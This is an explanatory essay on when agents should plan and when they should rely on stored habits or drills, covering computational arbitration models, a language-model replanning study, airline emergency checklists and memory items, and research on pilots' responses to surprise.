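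This account predicts that an agent will plan in a rarely visited state, because the agent never gets past the early stage in which data are scarce. Daw and colleagues also expect sudden changes in a task to favour planning, because such changes make old data irrelevant. But a long search adds noise, and stored values do relatively well where one state can lead at random to many others, as when one failure may set off several more. The variance also reflects only the possibilities in the model. A pilot whose model omits water in the fuel may be very certain of a wrong diagnosis. Because both systems finish their calculations before the agent compares them, the rule also doesn't account for losses from delay.

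### Putting a price on deliberation

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray explicitly included time in their model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). Their agent starts from its stored values, which are again uncertain, and calculates how much it would gain by learning an action's exact value. It gains only if the new information would change its choice, either because the apparent best action turns out worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out better than the apparent best. The value of perfect information is the average gain, weighted by how likely each possible value is.

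The reward an agent gives up by deliberating is the deliberation time multiplied by its recent average reward per second. If the value of perfect information about an action exceeds this amount, the agent works out the action's value by planning. Otherwise it uses the action's stored average value.

Suppose action A has a stored value of 10, and action B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 14. The agent would choose A, because B averages 8. Learning B's exact value would let the agent gain 4 if B is worth 14 and nothing if B is worth 2, so the information is worth 2 on average. If deliberation takes three seconds and the agent has been earning 0.5 per second, it gives up 1.5 by deliberating. That is less than 2, so it should plan. After more training, the agent may know that B is worth either 7 or 9. It is still unsure of B's value, but it would choose A in either case, so it acts at once.

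In the simulated devaluation test, an agent with 40 training trials was still planning when the food lost its value, so it immediately pressed less. An agent with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, so it kept pressing. It later resumed planning because the test gave no food. Its average reward fell, so it gave up less reward by taking time to plan, and its stored values for the two actions moved closer together.

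For a well-practised choice between two options of very different value, the 2011 model predicts a habit, because knowing the values more precisely wouldn't change the choice, whereas the earlier model by Daw and colleagues predicts continued planning. When the two options are equally good, both models predict planning, which matches the behaviour of the rats with two foods. The 2011 model also fits changes in response time. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people responded more slowly while working out which response was right than when applying a rule they had found, and they slowed down again after the rule changed.

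In a rarely visited state, stored values are usually vague and overlap, so the 2011 model predicts planning if there is time. This prediction has two weaknesses in emergencies. The model assumes that planning reveals the true values, but Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray acknowledge that deliberation wastes time when neither the habitual nor the planning system has good information. The model also uses recent rewards to estimate the loss from delay, and in an emergency those rewards mostly reflect the calm period before it. Suppose each second of delay loses 10, but an agent with the 95% response still estimates the loss at 2. The agent will plan and lose 110 on average, when acting at once would have lost 50.

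### Planning part of the way

An agent doesn't have to choose between full planning and none. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe a strategy they call plan-until-habit. The agent predicts the rewards of its first few steps and then adds the stored value of the state it expects to reach. For three steps,

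Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ Q_habit(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state after the third step and a′ is the action the agent would take there. With no steps of planning, this is pure habit, and with enough steps it is pure planning.

In an emergency, an agent may need to plan only as far as the next familiar situation, where it can rely on stored values. A pilot whose engine has stopped over unfamiliar country might plan only the turn and the glide to a field, because the final approach is like hundreds of others and the pilot can judge from experience how good a position is for landing. If the agent stops planning earlier, the stored value it relies on may be no better than a guess.

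To see whether people do this, Keramati and colleagues gave 30 London students a game with three stages. The first two stages each offered a choice between two images. Each image led to one place 70% of the time and to another 30%. One of the four final places held a reward, which moved after about five rounds. Fifteen students had two seconds for each choice and played 350 rounds. The other fifteen had 0.7 seconds and played 500.

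The players' first choice after a win showed how far ahead they were planning. If an unlikely turn at the second stage had led to the reward, a player planning the whole route would switch first choices, because the other one led to that final place more reliably. A player planning only one step would return to the second-stage place that had just led to the reward. A purely habitual player would repeat the winning first choice, even if an unlikely turn at the first stage had led to the win.

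Both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning, and the best statistical model of their first choices included no pure habit. The hurried group showed less full planning and, after wins but not after losses, more one-step planning. At the second stage, where only one step remained, habit had an average weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other.

Time pressure therefore seems to shorten people's plans before it eliminates them, though each group had only 15 people. The account predicts that an agent in a rarely visited state will plan as deeply as time allows. The experiment didn't test this, because every player saw the same few places hundreds of times.

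### Tasks in which planning earns nothing extra

The three-stage game is a longer version of the two-step task, which researchers have used for years to measure how much people plan. In the two-step task, a player's first choice leads to one of two places 70% of the time and to the other 30%, and the player then makes a second choice. The chance of a reward from each of the four final options drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

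In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated 201 rounds of a task with players ranging from pure habit to pure planning, across many learning rates and amounts of randomness. Planning earned almost nothing extra in any of these conditions, or in a second version of the task. In a third version, planning earned slightly more, but only for players unlike the typical participant.

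They traced the problem to five features of the task:

- The final options are too similar. Their chances of paying differ by about 17 percentage points on average, so a poor choice costs little.
- The chances change slowly enough for a habit to keep up.
- A planned first choice leads to the wrong place 30% of the time.
- Planning affects only the first choice, and a good second choice makes up for some of a bad first one.
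- Each outcome is only a win or a loss, which says little about how good an option is.

Changing one of the five features at a time helped only modestly. Kool and colleagues then designed a task that changed all five. Planning earned more in this task, and people planned more in it than in the original without being told to.

They favour the explanation that people treat planning as effort and weigh that effort against the reward it is likely to bring. Their follow-up experiment in 2017 supports this. People planned more when the rewards were larger, but only in a task where planning earned more than habit. People had little reason to plan in the original two-step task, so their low levels of planning there don't show that they can't plan.

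The five features also help to predict which emergencies are worth planning for in the moment. When an engine stops at 500 feet, the options differ enormously in value, the situation has changed faster than any habit could adjust, and no later choice can make up for a bad turn. These features all favour planning, but the shortage of time counts against it. With a minor electrical fault in cruise, most first steps are reversible, so careful planning helps less.

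The cost-benefit account predicts that an agent will plan in a rarely visited state when the stakes are high and it expects planning to do better than habit. But the agent has little evidence of how well planning works in that state, so it has to estimate this from other situations. A pilot whose habits have worked well on a thousand ordinary flights may therefore underestimate how much planning would help.

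### A program that learns when to plan

These accounts describe people and animals, but Labiosa and Hanna trained an artificial arbitrator to choose between a planner and a reactive policy, which maps each situation directly to an action. The reactive policy consisted of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on some of the tasks. The arbitrator received a score for the networks' uncertainty, because uncertain or conflicting outputs probably mean the situation is unlike their training data. It also received the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, and it kept the last four sets of these inputs.

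Labiosa and Hanna left the situation itself out of the arbitrator's input because an arbitrator that relied on a situation's details would have the same trouble with unfamiliar situations as the reactive policy.

At each decision, the arbitrator could take one reactive step or ask for a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then carried out without revising it. Each action took one unit of time, and planning took half a unit for every step of the plan, so a ten-step plan took 15 units to make and carry out. Reinforcement learning trained the arbitrator to reach the goal in as little time as possible.

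The five environments were a puzzle where the agent pushes three boxes onto targets, a room with a key and a locked door, a robot arm reaching around obstacles, a maze, and an open space with obstacles. Each had 20 tasks, and the reactive policy had trained on half of them. The table gives the average total cost in units of time, so lower is better. The last column shows the share of the arbitrator's decisions that were reactive.

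| Environment | Arbitrator | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans | Reactive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Open space | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 20% |

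The arbitrator beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. It needed less than half the time of the best fixed strategy with the robot arm and a little over half in box pushing, but only 8% less time in the key-and-door room and 4% less in the open space. Box pushing is the only environment with irreversible mistakes, since a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. The comparison doesn't include a simple hand-written rule, such as planning whenever uncertainty passes a threshold, so it's unclear how much of the gain required learning.

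Labiosa and Hanna then removed one input at a time. The average cost across the environments rose from 24.1 to 43.5 without the history, to 36.8 without the uncertainty score, to 27.0 without the previous choice, and to 25.7 without the distance. Without the uncertainty score, the arbitrator did no better than the best fixed strategy in four of the five environments. In box pushing, removing the history raised the cost to 110.7, probably because the arbitrator could no longer detect whether the agent was making progress, but removing the distance lowered the cost to 20.9.

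The arbitrator planned less as the penalty for time spent planning increased, but its mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It had learned when to plan but not how to adjust the length of its plans to the penalty, which the students in the three-stage game did to some extent. It also planned less when actions sometimes went wrong at random. A small amount of this noise raised the share of reactive decisions from about 45% to 70% and cut long plans from about 20% to 5%, because errors build up when an agent follows a long plan without checking it. With more noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again.

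When the reactive policy had trained on every task, the arbitrator stopped planning altogether. The same happened in three environments where the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's solutions.

These results show that an arbitrator can learn to detect when a reactive policy can't handle a situation, but they don't show that it can do so for rare events. The reactive policy hadn't been trained on half of the default tasks, so the arbitrator had many unfamiliar situations to learn from. The planner used a perfect model, so planning was as reliable in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. The environment also didn't change while the agent planned. A closer test of rare events would make one task in 10,000 unfamiliar and give the planner a model trained on the other 9,999.

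### When should a language-model agent plan?

An agent built on a language model can plan by writing out what it intends to do before it acts. The plan is then a stored response, and at each step the agent has to decide whether to follow it or write a new one. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) define the advantage of planning as the expected improvement from replacing the old plan with a new one. They weigh this against the text the model has to generate, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often, which is worst when the plans are poor. A new plan becomes more valuable as the old one goes out of date, especially after a surprising observation.

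They first tested Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, by telling it to plan at fixed intervals. It played Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, and a search game on a network of points. In both, it did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the search game, it backtracked most when it planned at every step. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either at every step or not at all.

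Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues recorded 1,024 games in which the large model planned at varying intervals, trained a smaller model with 8 billion parameters to imitate them, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. In Crafter the small model slightly outscored the large one, by 0.387 to 0.379, while generating 85% less text. It also did better than a small model trained on the same games with the plans removed. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning produced an agent that did worse when it could plan than when it couldn't.

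The trained agent could also follow plans that a person wrote during the game. With this help it collected diamonds, which it never did on its own. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at judging from instructions alone when to plan.

Paglieri and colleagues' finding shows that replanning can do harm even when delay does not, because an agent that keeps changing its plan may finish nothing. The rule at the start of this section leaves out this harm. Both games waited while the model wrote, so the experiment measured the harm from too much planning without any harm from delay. An agent handling a live fault in a computer system would face both.

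### Learning to arbitrate from very few emergencies

An agent has to judge when to plan and when to rely on habit, and because emergencies are rare, it gets little practice at making that judgment in them, just as it gets little practice at responding to them. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) reports that people adjust how much they plan over many rounds of a task. They learned to plan more when planning was useful. In other conditions they learned to plan less, and ended up planning too little even after accounting for the effort of thinking. Someone who learns from routine work that planning rarely helps could carry that lesson into an emergency.

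An agent could in principle count how often its plans and its stored responses succeed in a given emergency. It would need to see each method used about 144 times to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 95% one by two standard errors. If the emergency happens on one flight in 100,000, that takes about 29 million flights. Distinguishing 99% from 60% takes only about seven emergencies with each method, but that is still about 1.4 million flights, and a stored response with the 60% rate would fail in about three of its seven emergencies.

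The agent can do better if it learns a general sign of trouble from common situations and applies it to rare ones. Labiosa and Hanna's uncertainty score could work this way, since a rule such as "plan when the networks disagree" doesn't refer to any particular situation. But networks trained on the same data may all agree on the same wrong action in a situation missing from that data, and the arbitrator would then not trigger planning.

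For foreseeable emergencies, a designer can decide beforehand when the pilot should stop to plan. The designer can estimate how long the pilot will have, how often a fixed response would be right and how quickly the situation will get worse, and then specify which steps to carry out at once and where there is time to think. The pilot still has to recognise the emergency, but doesn't have to decide during it whether planning is worth the delay.

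## When does a checklist or memorised drill beat thinking on the spot?

Engineers and test pilots write an airliner's emergency checklists in advance, so they can try steps in a simulator and change any that make things worse. A checklist helps the crew only if its writers foresaw the failure and the pilots recognise it and carry out the right steps.

### How airlines make and use emergency procedures

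Aircraft manufacturers write the first version of each checklist and airlines adapt it, so two airlines flying the same aircraft can have quite different checklists. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014), a study for NASA, compared 11 sets of checklists from seven North American airlines. Each set had between 162 and 383 checklists for emergencies and lesser faults. Crews usually keep them in a quick reference handbook, though some aircraft also show them on a screen.

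The crew first has to identify the failure. An alert often makes this much easier, because its wording matches the title of a checklist. The Airbus A320 displays the steps automatically, with the most urgent first. But 13% to 36% of the checklists in each set were for conditions that had no matching alert. For example, no sensor in these aircraft detects a fuel leak directly. The pilots may see only a warning that one tank holds more fuel than another, so they have to work out why and remember that there is a checklist for fuel leaks.

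The pilots then perform any memory items and turn to the written checklist. Typically one pilot flies while the other reads out the steps. Some steps apply only in certain conditions, such as icing, so the pilot reading also has to decide which to skip.

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, note that emergency checklists reduce differences between pilots and help a crew to coordinate. These are advantages over thinking on the spot, even when the thinking is good. If a captain works out a response alone, the first officer doesn't know what should come next and can't easily spot a missing step, whereas both pilots can follow a printed list.

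### The argument over memory items

Crews memorise some checklist steps, called memory items, because some emergencies leave no time to read. *Checklist Memory Items* (Maltby, 2013), a review written by a trainee at the European Aviation Safety Agency, gives the US Federal Aviation Administration's definition. A step qualifies if stopping to find the checklist could lead to loss of control of the aircraft, incapacitation of a crew member, or damage that would make it unlikely the crew could continue safely.

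Putting on an oxygen mask is better memorised than read from a checklist, because a pilot without oxygen may soon be unable to read. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian describes a 1996 Boeing 727 flight on which the flight engineer dealt with an air-conditioning fault without consulting the checklist. He opened a valve he should have closed, and the cabin rapidly lost pressure. He, the captain and the lead flight attendant all briefly lost consciousness. The first officer, who had put on his mask immediately, brought the aircraft down and landed it. The first officer was right to act before reading anything, but the engineer had time to read the checklist and would have avoided the emergency by doing so.

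Pilots disagree about how many steps are urgent enough to memorise. The columnist in Air Facts Journal's *Checklist vs. memory items* flies a King Air 350i, a twin-engine turboprop with 27 memorised steps. Six are for the failure of both generators, although the battery can run the essential equipment for at least 30 minutes. He would train pilots to recover from a stall by reflex and have them read almost everything else from a checklist. Several former military pilots replied that memorised steps had saved their lives. Another reader noted that regulators approved the King Air for a single pilot, who has nobody to read a checklist aloud. The same reader added that more than half of the 27 steps amount to putting on a mask and then opening the handbook.

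The main objection to memorised drills is that people forget them. Maltby cites an experiment by de Quervain and colleagues in which cortisone, at the levels the body reaches under acute stress, made people worse at recalling a list of words. A pilot reciting the steps for an engine fire also relies on recall, and surprise may make that harder still. However, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) conclude in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* that stress affects well-practised movements, such as handling the flight controls, much less than it affects reasoning and working memory. A memory item that a pilot has physically performed many times should therefore be more reliable than one the pilot has only learned to recite.

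Evidence from routine flying also suggests that practice matters. Maltby describes a study by Nowinski and colleagues of 75 memory lapses reported by pilots. In 74 of them, the pilot forgot to do something at the intended moment, and in the other, the pilot couldn't remember something they had learned. But pilots perform most routine tasks on every flight, whereas they may never perform a given memory item outside a simulator.

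Airlines differ widely in how much they require pilots to memorise. Burian's 11 sets contained between 1 and 87 memory items. For a loss of cabin pressure in the Boeing 737, one airline had 3 and another had 10. The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends fewer than four in any one drill and at most six for a crew of two or more, according to Maltby. Some drills lead straight into others, so a pilot might have to recall as many as 17 items in a row.

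The items can also be complicated. About 12% of those Burian coded were conditions to check, times to wait for, or notes and explanations, rather than actions. "If this light stays on and the temperature is still rising, shut the engine down" is one line on a card, but a pilot working from memory has to recall two conditions and an action, then judge whether both conditions hold.

As a compromise, many airlines now print the memory items on a quick reference card or on the handbook's cover, where a pilot can find them within seconds. When one airline introduced such a card for its 737s, it also cut the memory items from 70 to 30. Some airlines that have the card still expect pilots to know everything on it by heart.

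### Testing 737 pilots without warning

Airline pilots generally do well on memory items in their regular checks, but they know when these checks are coming and study for them. Au, in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots who hadn't prepared. He approached them at a major US airline's crew base and told them he was studying the aircraft's alerting system. Each pilot sat in front of a poster of the cockpit, with the airline's handbook within reach. Au described five failures and asked what the pilot would do. One pilot guessed the real purpose, so Au analysed the other 15. They averaged more than 13,000 flying hours, and their last check had been about six months earlier.

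Many of them misidentified the failure, so they had trouble before they reached the first step. In one scenario, an engine showed no oil pressure while the pilot was starting it on the ground. Ten pilots chose the correct checklist, for abandoning an engine start. Four chose the one for low oil pressure, which matched the warning light, and one thought no checklist was necessary.

Reading the steps helped only the pilots who thought about what they were reading. Two of the four realised their mistake when the checklist led to a second checklist, for engine failure in flight, with steps such as preparing to land on one engine, which made no sense for an aircraft on the ground. Another pilot read the irrelevant steps aloud and skipped them until he came to the one that shut the engine down.

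The pilots did worst when the engine surged, meaning the airflow through it became unstable. Only one went straight to the correct checklist. A second started with the checklist for engine fire and switched after Au used the word "surging". The other 13 ended up with checklists for engine failure, fire or overheating. Pilots most worried by the banging noises tended to choose the fire checklist, which also covers severe damage, and those who focused on the exhaust temperature looked under overheating. Across all the scenarios, Au counted 23 errors in choosing a checklist and attributed 20 of them to fixation on a single cue.

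The pilots also left out memory items, performed them in the wrong order and added steps of their own. Au focused on the added steps, most of which were responses to the failure of both engines. Pilots often added a step because of how they believed the aircraft worked, and some of those beliefs were wrong.

| Failure | Added step | Why the pilot added it | Problem with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
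| Both engines | Wait three seconds before restarting | Belief from military flying that excess fuel needs time to clear | Delays the restart |
| Both engines | Switch on both igniters by hand | To help the engine light | The correct memory item already does this |
| Both engines | Let the engines overheat during the restart | To get an engine running at any cost | Could ruin an engine that was undamaged |
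| Cabin pressure | Close a valve in the air supply | To help restore the pressure | The valve is normally closed already |
| Runaway stabiliser | Use the electric trim switches in the opposite direction | One pilot had stopped a real runaway this way | Could work, but wasn't in the checklist |

These pilots were planning with their own models of the aircraft. When a model was wrong, they lost time or risked making the failure worse. A correct model, as theirs may have been for the trim switches, might have let them solve the problem sooner than following the checklist would have.

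We probably can't infer from the study how often pilots make these errors in flight. The stress of a real emergency, which a poster doesn't cause, would tend to make performance worse. But the poster also lacks the instruments and sounds of a real cockpit, and each pilot worked without a colleague who might have caught a mistake. Au deliberately chose failures that had no alert of their own, which made them harder to identify. No comparison group read the steps from a card, so the study shows that recall is unreliable but not how much a card would help.

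### When reading is faster than remembering

An earlier validation study by W. R. Hamman, which Au cites without a date, did compare the two, using a quick reference checklist at United Airlines. Crews made an emergency descent either from memory or by reading the checklist. Those who read the checklist took longer to finish the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner. Some crews working from memory had forgotten to raise the speedbrake, panels on the wings that add drag and let the aircraft descend faster.

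Reading a checklist can save time overall if it stops a crew from forgetting a step. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an aircraft descends from 35,000 to 10,000 feet at 6,000 feet a minute with the speedbrake and 4,000 without it. The descent takes 4 minutes 10 seconds with the speedbrake and 6 minutes 15 seconds without. If reading the checklist delays the descent by 30 seconds, the crew still reaches 10,000 feet 95 seconds before a crew that forgot the speedbrake.

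In this example, a crew that reads the checklist gets down 30 seconds later than one that remembers the speedbrake, and reading is faster on average only if more than 24% of crews working from memory forget it. This is the same trade-off as in deciding whether to plan, with reading time in place of thinking time. Au writes that crews omitted the speedbrake "occasionally" but gives neither the number of crews nor their times. One or two very slow descents could have produced the result. The study was also an airline's test of its own new checklist, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

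Better evidence comes from surgery. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals. The teams faced 106 simulated crises in total, such as severe bleeding or cardiac arrest. Each team had a set of checklists available for a randomly assigned half of its crises and worked from memory for the rest. The researchers counted how many critical steps the teams missed.

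Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists, and every team did better with the checklists. After the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for practice and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 28% of the risk without one.

Because each team worked both with and without checklists, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The teams working from memory could also reason about the patient, so the study compared checklists with everything that trained people can do without them. It favoured the checklists in one respect, because the researchers had chosen crises that the checklists covered. They measured whether teams performed the recommended steps, and performing them is a good sign for the patient but doesn't prove that more patients would survive.

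### When the checklist doesn't fit

Real emergencies often differ from the ones in the handbook. Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 reports that flight crews and others had filed about emergencies and lesser faults. The researchers called 22 of the events "textbook", which generally meant a single fault that crews practise in simulators and that has a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of these well, but only 6 of the other 85.

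People usually file these reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often crews succeed. The contrast between the two groups is still striking, but the checklist may not account for all of it, because textbook emergencies are also simpler and crews have practised them.

The crew of US Airways flight 1549 used a checklist written for a different situation from the one they faced. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took control and asked the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, for the checklist for a loss of thrust on both engines. Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

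According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 accident report, the manufacturer had designed the checklist for an engine failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have time for several restart attempts. It ran to three pages and had three parts. Skiles completed most of the first part, which was about restarting the engines. The geese had damaged them too badly to restart, but the crew had no way of knowing this, and they never reached the instructions for landing on water. The investigators still agreed that it was the most suitable checklist in the handbook.

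Before he asked for the checklist, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The checklist put this step later. The investigators concluded that starting it early had helped, because it maintained electrical power and so preserved the flight computers' protection against a stall.

He was acting on his own understanding of the aircraft, as Au's pilots did when they added steps. He was right, and the step would have done little harm if he had been wrong. Letting an engine overheat is much riskier, because the pilot can't undo the damage. Crews that improvise after finishing a checklist can also do damage they can't undo. In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 completed every relevant checklist for a fault in the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and kept troubleshooting. Burian writes that this appears to have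 made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed into the Pacific.

Flight 1549 also shows that a crew of two can plan and use a stored response at the same time. Skiles worked through the restart steps while Sullenberger flew and compared places to land. In simulations after the accident, pilots who turned back immediately sometimes reached a runway. The one attempt that allowed 35 seconds for the crew to understand what had happened ended in a crash. Sullenberger couldn't have learned from a low-altitude checklist whether he could reach LaGuardia, because that depended on his position, height and speed. But the checklist could have spared Skiles some of the restart steps and let him start preparing for landing sooner.

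Five years later, the checklists that Burian examined still had this weakness. All 11 sets included a checklist for the failure of both engines, but none of these checklists had an early exit for a crew close to the ground. Only two included steps from the checklist for landing on water. Four ended on the assumption that at least one engine had restarted.

Sometimes no checklist exists for the problem. In March 2000, the captain's and first officer's instruments began to show different readings as their Boeing 737 climbed away from an airport. The captain searched the handbook and found nothing that applied. The weather was good and the crew returned safely. Mechanics later found a damaged sensor on the outside of the aircraft. Burian argues that designers can't anticipate every failure but should at least cover the common and predictable ones, including the ways computers can receive false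 data.

### Designing checklists for people under stress

Burian and her NASA colleagues studied why crews have trouble with checklists even when a suitable one exists. They interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, abnormal situations or accidents, watched a similar number of pilots in simulators, and examined checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines. They found that designers often assume the people using a checklist will be calmer and better informed than they actually are.

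Stress narrows attention, so a pilot may fixate on one warning and miss others. Crews in simulators often choose the low-oil-pressure checklist after an engine has stopped, much as some of Au's pilots did during the engine start. A checklist can help by starting with other signs to check. If the low-oil-pressure checklist began with a check that the engine was still running, the crew would immediately see that they had the wrong checklist.

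Crews also have to find the right checklist. In 1980, the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes looking for the cargo-fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section and they never found it. All 301 people on board died, though the search was only one of several things that went wrong. Burian recommends listing a checklist under every name that a pilot might try, and putting urgent ones in more than one section.

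Arithmetic is another common difficulty. Some faults increase the distance an aircraft needs to land, and one handbook gave multipliers from 1.1 to 1.725 for working out the new distance. Several crews in simulators struggled with the calculation, and instructors sometimes told them just to double the normal distance. Doubling is safe for all of those multipliers, but it could lead a crew to reject a runway that was long enough. A designer could avoid both problems by printing the calculated distances.

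Checklists also take time that a crew may not have. Investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more, but the aircraft hit the sea about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed a strange smell. Burian suggests placing exits at several points in a long checklist, so that a crew can abandon it and land if the fire is out of control or the ground is close. The order of the steps matters too. In three of the fuel-leak checklists in her later study, the instruction to divert to a nearby airport came in the middle or at the end, by which time the aircraft would have less fuel to get there.

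A longer checklist is sometimes better. A hydraulic fault in cruise may affect the flaps, brakes and steering an hour later, when the crew is busy with the landing and may have forgotten the fault. Burian and colleagues found no accepted standard for how much a checklist should include about these later effects. One approach is to put everything the crew will need for the rest of the flight into a single checklist. The list gets longer, but the pilots don't have to jump between pages and risk losing their place.

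With an electronic checklist, sensors can detect a fault and bring up the matching page. On the Boeing 777, each completed step turns green, so an interrupted pilot can see where to resume. Electronic checklists help less with failures that no sensor detects, which are also the ones pilots find hardest to identify.

Much of this advice comes from accidents, interviews and general research on stress. Burian's 2014 study compared the documents without observing anyone using them, and she says many of the design questions still need experiments. One concerns an aircraft that starts to roll or turn without the pilots' input. A jammed rudder, a jammed aileron or a trim fault can cause this, and each may have its own checklist. In 9 of the 11 sets, the pilots had to work out the cause before choosing one. Burian proposes testing a single checklist for all such events, with first steps that don't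 require the crew to know the cause.

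## Why do drilled pilots fail when surprised, and which training helps?

A pilot can know a drill well and still not use it when an emergency looks different from the one in training. In 2013 NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary of their study, reports that all 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form pilots practise. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they hadn't met in training.

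Geven's explanation for this is that recognising an emergency is a skill of its own, which pilots have to learn. The pilots had shown that they knew the drills, so forgetting can't be the cause. But a pilot has to select a drill before performing it, and a predictable exercise removes that step. A pilot who knows that wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, is coming next only has to remember how to respond.

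Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pilot recognises 95% of expected failures but only 50% of unexpected ones, and performs the right drill for 98% of the failures they recognise. The pilot then responds correctly to 93% of expected failures and 49% of unexpected ones. Perfecting the drill would raise the rate for unexpected failures only to 50%, while training that improved recognition of them from 50% to 70% would raise it to 69%.

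### What surprise does to a pilot

Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, uses the idea of a frame to explain why pilots can fail to recognize what is happening. A frame is a person's understanding of the current situation, which connects their observations and gives them meaning. A pilot's frame for a normal descent includes what the instruments should show, what will happen next and which actions are appropriate, so it combines part of a world model with stored responses. The frame also directs attention, so pilots may overlook information it leads them to consider unlikely.

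Surprise is a mismatch between what a pilot observes and what the frame led the pilot to expect. The pilot can dismiss the observation as a mistake, add a detail to the frame, or replace the frame with a different one. Replacing the frame, called reframing, takes effort, and people tend to avoid it. Until pilots reframe, the right drill may not come to mind, because it belongs to a frame they aren't using.

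Theories of arbitration mostly assume that the agent knows which state it is in. A surprised pilot may be wrong about the state, and would then retrieve the wrong action even if every stored value were correct.

Startle is a fast bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. A lightning strike can startle a pilot who immediately understands what happened, and a slow fuel leak can surprise a pilot without startling them. Landman describes an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, once normally and once after a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The noise gave them no reason to change their plan, but a third of them began the climb late.

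Both reactions can cause stress, which makes reframing harder. Stress narrows attention and makes it difficult to switch between complex tasks. People under stress also prefer familiar, simple solutions, even when available information shows that these don't fit.

A wrong frame can cause errors without much stress, though. Landman misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banking, first in a simulator and then in flight, and asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon. The false expectation made some of them roll the wrong way. She argues that they did so too quickly for overwhelming startle or surprise to be the cause.

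Something similar may have happened on Flash Airlines flight 604 in 2004. The captain had begun a long climbing turn to the left, and the aircraft then rolled to the right so slowly that his sense of balance couldn't detect it. When the first officer told him they were turning right, he replied, "How turning right?" He seemed to accept the correction, but then rolled further right until he lost control. Landman's interpretation is that he was still reading the instruments as if the aircraft were turning left. Some parties to the investigation haven't ruled out other causes.

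### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Casner and his colleagues didn't report checking that the unfamiliar emergencies had surprised the pilots, so some may just have been harder. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues kept the emergency the same, a stall, and changed only what the pilots expected, apart from one distraction. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot recovers mainly by lowering the nose.

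Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, were briefed on stall recovery and practised it in a simulator. They repeated the last exercise until they could lower the nose quickly and firmly enough. Each pilot then faced the same stall in two tests, whose order varied between pilots. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose without the pilots' knowledge.

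For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that it would happen as they crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, the pilots believed they had finished with stalls and moved on to a study of motion illusions. Just before the stall, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so they were looking away from the instruments when it began.

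| What the pilot did | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle at least two seconds before using the yoke or pedals | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose, with no strong roll or rudder input at about the same time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to stall warnings and avoided setting off more | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
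| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria in the unexpected stall than in the expected one, and none met more. Stress probably wasn't the main reason, since heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions and anxiety ratings didn't differ significantly. Pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 in the expected stall and 8.4 in the unexpected one. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch", which is close to reframing.

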